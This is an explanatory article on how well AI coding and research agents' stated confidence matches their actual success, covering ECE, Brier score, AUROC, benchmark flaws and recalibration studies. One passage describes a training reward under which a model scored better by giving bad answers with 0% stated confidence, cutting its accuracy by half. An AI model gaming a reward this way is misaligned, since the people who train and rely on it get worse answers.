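# Calibration of AI Agents' Self-Assessed Uncertainty Against Their Actual Error Rates

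## What calibration means for an agent and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, such as reading files, running commands, searching and editing, and then reports back. Agents make mistakes, and the people who use them seldom have time to check all their work. An agent's own signs of doubt could show people where to look, if those signs tend to appear where the mistakes are. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final report. An agent is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the probabilities it states match how often it succeeds, so that 70% of the runs to which it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed.

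*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's attempt at a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The task was to make the search function of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return one more identifier. The agent's one-line change, which added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, failed. A second instance of the same model, which could read the code but not run the tests, had estimated an 85% chance that the change was correct. Another instance, told to look for bugs, noticed that the function that assembles the response would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

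The 85% and the 25% are stated confidences. The agent could also have expressed doubt earlier, through a clarification request, which asks the user for missing information or a choice (for example, whether the identifier should appear in every search result or only on demand). Or it could have expressed doubt at the end, in its completion claim, the final statement that the task is done. If the agent adds "I did not check the response", the user has more information than if it just says "done". Calibration in the strict sense applies only to stated confidences, because only they come with a number. But all three signals can be tested for whether they separate the runs that fail from the runs that succeed.

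### What counts as an error

Calibration can't be scored until someone has decided which runs failed. On coding benchmarks, a run fails if the agent's change doesn't pass a set of tests hidden from the agent. A user judges whether the software now does what they wanted, including things they never thought to write down.

The two verdicts can differ in either direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they enforce details missing from the task description, while others check so little that half-finished work passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) gives an example, also from OpenLibrary, in which the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. An agent that followed its instructions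 and stated 95% confidence would be recorded as overconfident. An earlier audit, in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined. That figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because the audit covered a selection of tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the total.

When an agent produces a written answer, another language model usually grades it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), such a grader agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of a checked sample. Even an error rate of 5 to 10% can noticeably change the measured gap between confidence and success. For example, an agent with an average stated confidence of 70% and 45 recorded successes in 100 runs appears overconfident by 25 percentage points. If the grader wrongly marked five successful runs as failures,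 the agent is actually overconfident by 20 points.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c$ for the confidence an agent states and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use the standard definition: the agent is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it states. The condition concerns groups of runs, never a single one. It also concerns whole runs, and an agent can meet it at each step while missing it for the task.

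An agent can be calibrated without knowing anything about the particular run it is assessing. If its base rate, the share of its runs that succeed, is 45%, it can simply state 45% confidence every time. This constant answer lacks discrimination, which means assigning higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. An agent can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated, for example by stating 90% confidence on every run that will succeed and 80% on every run that will fail.

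Meteorologists worked out most of this long before language models existed. In 1950 the *Monthly Weather Review* published Glenn Brier's method for scoring probability forecasts. Murphy split Brier's score into its components in 1973, and Dawid's well-calibrated forecaster of 1982 fits the definition above, as Lin and colleagues recount. The best-known early test on language models came from Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, who tested whether models know what they know. They found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when given a suitable prompt, and they also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. Those models answered exam questions in a single reply, with no tools, no files to damage and no long chain of decisions behind the answer. Kaddour and colleagues adapted the idea to agents as "P(IS)", the probability that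 "I succeed".

### Scoring one hundred runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It states 80% confidence on 50 of them and succeeds on 25. It states 60% confidence on the other 50 and succeeds on 20. Its overall success rate (the base rate) is 45%, and its average stated confidence is 70%.

The most common score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires sorting the runs into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and success rate in each, and averaging the gaps by the size of the group:

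$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of those runs that succeed, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated confidence. For the example, the sum is $0.5\times|0.50-0.80|+0.5\times|0.40-0.60| = 0.25$.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. For the agent above, this is $0.70-0.45=0.25$, the same as its ECE, because the agent is overconfident in both groups. An agent that is overconfident on half its runs and underconfident by the same amount on the other half scores zero on this measure but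 has an ECE above zero.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between stated confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

At 80% confidence, a success adds 0.04 to the total and a failure adds 0.64. At 60%, a success adds 0.16 and a failure adds 0.36. The total over the 100 runs is 31, so the average score is 0.31, where lower is better.

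The square is there for a reason. If a run's true chance of success is $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. An agent cannot improve its expected score by shading its number up or down. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE lacks it, since anyone can push ECE toward zero by predicting the average accuracy on every item.

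Murphy's split shows where a Brier score comes from. Group the runs by the value stated, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the success rate in group $k$ and $\bar{y}$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base-rate term}}$$

Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and success rate, and it is zero under perfect calibration. Resolution grows as the groups' success rates spread away from the base rate, and it is subtracted because a useful signal produces that spread. The last term depends only on how often the agent succeeds. For the example, the split is $0.065-0.0025+0.2475=0.31$. The most informative term here is the resolution, 0.0025, which is about one percent of the 0.2475 maximum possible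 at this base rate. An agent reaches that maximum when one group holds all the successes and another all the failures.

The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), has an easy reading, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet. Draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

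$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j\mid Y_i=1,Y_j=0)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 45 successes and 55 failures, which form 2,475 pairs of one success and one failure. In 750 pairs, the success has a stated confidence of 80% and the failure 60%. In 1,225 the two tie, and in 500 the failure has the higher confidence. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(750+612.5)/2475$, or about 0.55. For comparison, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents stated at the end of web-research and expert-question tasks.

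Changing what the agent states, while leaving its 45 successes and 55 failures alone, pulls the scores apart:

| What the agent states | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 50 runs, 60% on 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 45% on every run | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 50% in place of 80%, 40% in place of 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 90% on every success, 80% on every failure | 0.485 | 0.395 | 0.3565 | 1.00 |

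The agent that always states 45% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing which runs to check. The agent in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, yet a reviewer would choose it over the others because every run it marks 80% needs work and every run it marks 90% is fine.

The third row is the original agent after recalibration, which uses past results to correct the stated probabilities. This often improves measured calibration. For one model, GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from stated to corrected probabilities and reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC of those estimates was 0.58, and a correction that preserves their order cannot raise it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount.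 They are right for a user who has no record of past results and must take "80%" at face value. For a user who has a record, AUROC matters more, because the record can be used to correct the probabilities but not their ranking.

Computing any of these scores requires a stated confidence and a verdict for each run, and most benchmarks already supply the verdict. Developers seldom report such scores, however. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense informally checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration scores.

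### Acting above a threshold

Confidence signals are most commonly used for selective prediction, which means acting or accepting the work when confidence is above a threshold and handing the case to someone else when it is below. Raising the threshold lowers the share of work that goes through (the coverage) and should lower the share of errors in it (the risk). For example, Kaddour and colleagues suggest sending changes with low estimates to human reviewers and accepting the rest automatically.

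With a threshold of 70%, the agent in the example passes 50 runs and hands the other 50 to reviewers. The reviewers find 30 failures, and another 25 go through unseen. If the reviewers had chosen 50 runs at random, they would have found about 27 or 28 failures. With an AUROC of 0.55, the agent's confidence identifies failures only slightly better than chance.

Calibration also determines where the threshold should sit. Suppose a review takes one hour and catches every failure, while a failure that slips through wastes four hours. Accepting a run with a chance $p$ of success then wastes $4(1-p)$ hours on average, which is less than the time a review takes whenever $p$ exceeds 75%. The user therefore accepts the runs marked 80%, expecting to lose 0.8 hours on each. Their true success rate is 50%, so the average loss is two hours, twice the time a review would have taken. With calibrated estimates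 of 50% and 40%, the user would have reviewed every run.

This kind of gate can also be applied during a run. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a separate draft model helps to estimate the chance that a coding agent's next action will succeed before the action takes effect. If the estimate is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives a hint about the likely failure and plans again, and after a fixed number of retries it stops with a low-confidence flag. Lin and colleagues note that the usual risk-coverage curves leave out the partial work, some of it hard to undo, that remains when an agent stops halfway.

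### Where the scores mislead

ECE depends on how the analyst groups the confidence values. For example, an agent might state 60% confidence on 50 runs and succeed in 40, then state 80% on another 50 and succeed in 30, so it succeeds less often when it is more confident. If the two values are in separate groups, the ECE is 0.20. If one group covers everything from 50% to 100%, average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancelling of opposite errors within a group as a basic weakness of the estimate.

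Language models make the problem worse because they tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its answers. Nearly all the data then falls in two or three bins, so a small shift in a bin boundary moves a large share of it. For GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice exam, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, even though the answers and stated confidences were the same each time. Since agents use so few values, an analyst with enough runs may do best to give each common value its own group, as in the 100-run example, and to report the groups beside the score.

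Getting enough runs is harder, because agent runs are slow and expensive, and many studies have a hundred or so. With samples that small, chance alone produces a calibration error, even for a perfectly calibrated agent. If such an agent's 100 runs fell evenly into ten bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.10. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that this bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of runs. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of runs, which gives four or five bins for 100 runs if the constant of proportionality is one.

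AUROC doesn't require bins, but it is still noisy. On 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) for one model's estimates before it began work and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) for its estimates afterwards. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared many confidence signals on tool-use tasks and found that a typical interval extended 0.10 to either side, even after they excluded cases with fewer than 20 runs of the rarer outcome. They treat their rankings within a single model and dataset as descriptive. Supporting a claim that one agent has an AUROC of 0.62 and another 0.55 takes many more than 100 runs.

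The base rate causes more confusion than either, because it affects nearly every score. An agent that states 95% confidence on every task looks well calibrated on a set where it succeeds 93% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about this case. The Brier score of an agent that always states its own base rate is 0.2475 at a base rate of 45% and 0.09 at 90%, though the agent is equally uninformative in both cases. The area under the precision-recall curve, a metric related to AUROC, has the base rate as its chance level. The values of 0.21 to 0.27 that Kaddour and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro are therefore close to chance, since its success rate is 22%.

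Overconfidence also increases with task difficulty. Michael and colleagues had eleven models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest versions, they tended to be underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this hard-easy effect in people. The simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy much more than confidence, so overconfidence grows on hard tasks and shrinks or reverses on easy ones. A new version of an agent can therefore appear better calibrated merely because it is more capable. If the agent in the example kept stating 70% on average while its success rate rose from 45% to 68%, its overconfidence would fall from 25 percentage points to 2 without any change in how it judges its own work.

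Differences in task difficulty can also raise AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent tried each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and assigns every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, since all ten attempts get the same number. In the paper's collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute an ordinary AUROC compare different tasks or different agents, so a high value may reflect only an ability to tell which tasks are hard. That ability is useful to a reviewer who has time to check only twenty of a hundred finished tasks, but not to someone deciding whether to stop one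 particular run.

The length of an agent's run is the confounder most likely to be mistaken for insight into its own errors. In question answering, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that some confidence signals fall as answers get longer, and that some automatic graders also mark longer answers down. The signal and the grader then agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Random grading errors only pull AUROC toward 0.5, but a bias that the grader shares with the signal pushes it systematically in one direction. Answer length alone, used as a confidence signal, was competitive with serious methods when graders matched words, but it came last when graders used a language model to judge meaning.

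The length of an agent's run is also confounded with task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112%. On such data, a confidence signal that simply declined with each step would appear to detect failure. But when they compared agents that solved a given task with agents that failed it, the effect reversed, and successful runs averaged 44.0 steps while failed runs averaged 39.6. Agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often, which explains the first result. The second result is confounded too, because the agents that solve a given task tend to be the stronger ones, which may just work differently.

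Comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task removes both influences, but it can use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues drew on a collection in which two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. Only 40.6% of the tasks for one model and 34.8% for the other had mixed outcomes, so thousands of runs contributed nothing to the comparison.

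## How agents' stated chances of success compare with their results

Agents usually state chances of success well above their actual success rates. Kaddour and colleagues measured the gap on a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task.

A second instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files and version history, but it couldn't edit anything or run the tests. Its first estimate, before the work began, was based only on the task description and the project. It made further estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, using the run so far, and a final one using the finished change. Using one model for both roles removes any difference in ability between the agent and the estimator.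 But the estimates are not quite self-assessments, because the estimator had no memory of doing the work.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
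| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

After the agents attempted the tasks, their average estimate of success exceeded their actual success rate by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 for Claude Opus 4.5. With a sample of 100 tasks, a 35% success rate has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

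Faulty tests can't fully account for this overconfidence either. OpenAI considers roughly 30% of the tasks broken. Even if GPT-5.2-Codex had made a correct change on every one of these and been marked as failing, its true success rate would be 65%, below its average estimate of 73%. Under the same assumption, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate would be 52%, compared with an estimate of 77%. Claude Opus 4.5's would be 57%, compared with an estimate of 61%, which would leave little overconfidence to explain. The real correction is surely smaller, since some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incorrect changes.

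The evidence on discrimination is much weaker. Only one of the seven intervals in the table lies entirely above 0.5, and it does so narrowly. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher. Gemini 3 Pro mostly gave estimates near 100%, whether or not the change worked.

All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the estimator had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the estimator's confidence and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. When an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the estimator first gave a 45% chance of success, citing a concern that nobody could know the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing the change it gave 82%, and the change failed. The explanation is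 reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if the timing of the estimate made no difference, all three models would differ in the same direction one time in four by chance, and agreement is more likely here because they faced the same tasks.

A model might also favour its own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's changes 51%. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own changes 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues read this as GPT-5.2-Codex favouring its own work and Gemini 3 Pro favouring the other model's. A simpler reading is that both models judged GPT-5.2-Codex's changes to be better, since both rated them about 20 points higher and those changes did succeed more often on the full 100 tasks. Both models were overconfident about their own and each other's changes, so favouritism can't be the main cause of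 the overconfidence.

### Doubt during the work

Average confidence fell across the checkpoints during the work, from 67% to 63% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 80% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 37% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a supervisor who stopped runs early when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

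An agent's calibration can improve without its estimates getting any better at picking out the failures. The ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex improved from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last because its estimates fell toward a low base rate of success, but its AUROC stayed near 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but that result is based on only 22 successes.

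Some agents become more overconfident as they work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software fixes. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. All ten configurations were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident during the task, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, grew much less overconfident.

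The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then slowly gained it on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten configurations had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call. For those four, seeing the work helped, contrary to the pattern in the table above.

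Differences between the two studies could explain why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. Kaddour and colleagues used an outside observer and told it to consider signs of confusion in the run. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, just after it had made progress. The models and tasks also differed, so it is not yet clear which difference matters.

### A search for bugs

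An ordinary reviewer reads the change and estimates whether it is correct. Under the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer first explores the surrounding code, looks for edge cases and failure modes, and reports what it found. This raises the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52. Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points, and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

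On a benchmark where most attempts fail, any prompt that lowers the estimated chances of success will improve calibration, even if the reviewer has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on working and failed changes. If the reviewer's search turns up real bugs, estimates should fall more on the failed changes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell 11 points on working changes and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt lowered estimates about equally for both. They fell 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. These larger differences suggest that the search found real bugs, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

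The prompt also changed how often the three models agreed. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks before starting work, and 13% of those shared predictions were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of these. Kaddour and colleagues see this as productive disagreement. Much of the gain in accuracy could come from lower estimates alone, since models that predict failure more often will be right more often when most attempts fail.

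### Platt scaling and its need for results

If a prompt only lowers every estimate, a record of past results can do the same job for less. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns a stated confidence $s$ into a corrected probability:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The analyst collects runs with known outcomes and chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make those outcomes most probable. Changing $b$ moves all the corrected probabilities up or down, while $a$ sets how strongly they change with the stated confidence. In the 100-run example of the previous section, the fit gives $a\approx2.03$ and $b\approx-1.62$, which corrects a stated 80% to 50% and a stated 60% to 40%.

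This correction lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. A record of past results could therefore supply anything the extra search had added. But estimates with an AUROC of 0.58 produce a nearly flat curve, so most of the corrected estimates were presumably close to the base rate of 35% and of little use for judging any single run.

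The same limit appears in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which covers two benchmarks of programming tasks. Platt scaling and isotonic regression (a more flexible method that can fit any curve that never falls) both cut the Brier score substantially. The Brier skill score, however, stayed close to zero. It compares the signal with a forecaster that always states the base rate:

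$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{base rate}}}$$

In the 100-run example, the rescaled estimates score 0.245 and a constant 45% scores 0.2475, which is a skill of just 1%.

Platt scaling also needs past runs that someone has marked as successes or failures, and these should come from the same agent on similar work. If an update raises the example agent's success rate from 45% to 68% while its stated confidence stays the same, the old curve will still return 45% on average, which is 23 points too low. Benchmarks come with labels, but a company using an agent on its own code has to pay people to check a sample of the work, and again when the agent changes.

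Kaddour and colleagues combined agents' estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Taking the higher gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest for either model, but also the worst overconfidence of any method. With labeled outcomes, rescaling could remove that overconfidence and keep the ranking, so the higher estimate may be the best signal to start from. Its advantage might not hold in a larger sample, though, and for Gemini 3 Pro it was no better than chance (0.51).

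### Deciding which work to accept

Overconfidence does harm when an agent acts on it. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts in series of nine. Each contract was for one short Python program from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. Throughout a series, the model could see everything that had happened in the earlier contracts.

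The 512 series mixed tasks that all the models had solved before with tasks they had all failed, so each contract had a 50% chance of success. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. A model that accepted every task it could solve and declined the rest would earn 50 cents per offer.

All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even after failing half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still became more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their AUROC barely improved. Declining tasks raises profit when they would have failed more than half the time, so even a weak ability to tell which tasks will fail helps an agent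 that stops accepting everything.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on inaccurate estimates. For example, if a model estimates a 75% chance of success on a contract, its expected gain based on that estimate is 50 cents, so accepting is rational. But if the true chance is 50%, the true expected gain is zero.

Their test of rationality has two steps. A rational agent accepts a contract when its estimated chance of success exceeds some threshold $p_T$, which may depend on its earnings so far, $w$. For every model, the best-fitting thresholds reproduced nearly all of the decisions. At the threshold, an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value it places on having earned $w$ dollars,

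$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Suppose an agent that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only when it is at least 70% confident of success. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1)\approx-2.33$, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. Because all the models were risk-averse in this sense, a modest drop in stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

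The evidence for rationality is less strong than it looks. The models wrote the estimate and the decision on one line, with the estimate first, so the decision may have followed from the number just written. The second step also adds little. Barkan and colleagues note that $u$ rises with earnings for every model, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation can be rearranged as

$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr],$$

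so once one step is upward, every step is, whatever thresholds between 0 and 1 go in. Only the consistency of the thresholds could have counted against rationality.

The risk aversion could also arise because an agent treats its own estimates of success as inflated. Such an agent would require an estimate of more than 50% before accepting, as would an agent that dislikes losses, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the decisions alone.

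### The kind of tool

Search results and program output give an agent very different evidence about whether it is right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search tool with a code interpreter, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions without tools, with tools, and with tools after reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taught it to use them. The researchers then averaged its confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

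On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each need several pieces of information, search raised the average confidence in wrong answers from 86% to 91%, and training raised it to 97%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the code interpreter lowered this confidence from 97% to 92%, and training lowered it to 87%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns results, which the agent takes as a sign that its answer is right.

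The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the search questions were about facts and the interpreter questions were about mathematics. Before training, the interpreter also cut accuracy on the AIME problems from 12.2% to 4.4%, so confidence may have dropped because the model had trouble using the tool. An average confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still very high. The measure also leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether the interpreter improved discrimination between right and wrong ones. The trained mathematics agent had an AUROC of 0.49 on the AIME problems, which is no better than chance.

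Xuan and colleagues then trained models to state their confidence more accurately. One reward they tried gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. At 0% confidence, however, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 points, so a model can avoid losing points by giving a bad answer and stating 0% confidence in it. On NQ, a set of ordinary search-engine questions, this reward cut the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.53 to 0.09 but also cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%.

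Their alternative keeps the two cases apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here a correct answer always earns at least 1 point and a wrong one never more than 0. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest at

$$q=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)},$$

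which equals $p$ only when $\beta_1=\beta_2$. With unequal weights, the reward itself would teach overconfidence or underconfidence.

With this reward, the same model's accuracy on NQ was 45.5%, its ECE fell to 0.30, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Rescaling its confidence scores couldn't have raised AUROC, so the model had learned something about which of its answers were wrong. ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions outside the training data, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the 2024 AIME problems. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not carry over to large agents on long tasks.

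### The effect of difficulty

The AIME result fits the hard-easy effect. The clearest evidence for this effect comes from single answers given without tools. LifeEval, the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, varies the difficulty while keeping the question the same. Official life tables give the exact probability that a guess falls within the allowed distance, so luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the score.

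When the guess only had to fall within 20 years, the models' average stated chance of success was 80.5%, and their true chance was 92.0%. Their true chance was 82 points higher than in the one-year version, but their stated chance was only 46 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.7's stated chances also varied too little with difficulty on exam questions. It stated an average of 81% on a set of logic puzzles and 84% on a set of reading questions, but correctly answered 42% of the puzzles and 98% of the reading questions.

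If agents behave the same way, part of their overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro comes from using a benchmark on which most attempts failed. The same agents might be roughly calibrated, or even underconfident, on routine work. This is an extrapolation from LifeEval, where a single answer involves no files, tools or earlier mistakes, and the stated confidence concerns a quantity that statisticians have already tabulated.

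### Newer and larger models

More capable models have not reliably been better at estimating their own chances of success. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks before attempting any. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most had an AUROC above chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to have a higher AUROC. Neither trend appeared among the GPT or Llama models, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models from the other two families.

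These estimates came from models with reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could solve such a short task in its reasoning before estimating its chance of success. The multi-step experiment on SWE-bench Verified included reasoning models, and they did no better than the others.

Reasoning looks more helpful in LifeEval, where Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.04 for reasoning models and 0.15 for chat models. Some of that advantage probably comes from memory, because a language model acting as judge found strong evidence that GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from the life tables in at least half of their answers. But the judge almost never found such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7 or for GPT-4o, a chat model, and on the answers without it, Claude's ECE was 0.04 and GPT-4o's was 0.08.

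Newer models have since replaced those in all of these studies. The closest thing to a replication on more recent agents is a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which is mainly about whether agents can keep track of time. The agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. *AgentTime* compares these scores with results on hidden tests.

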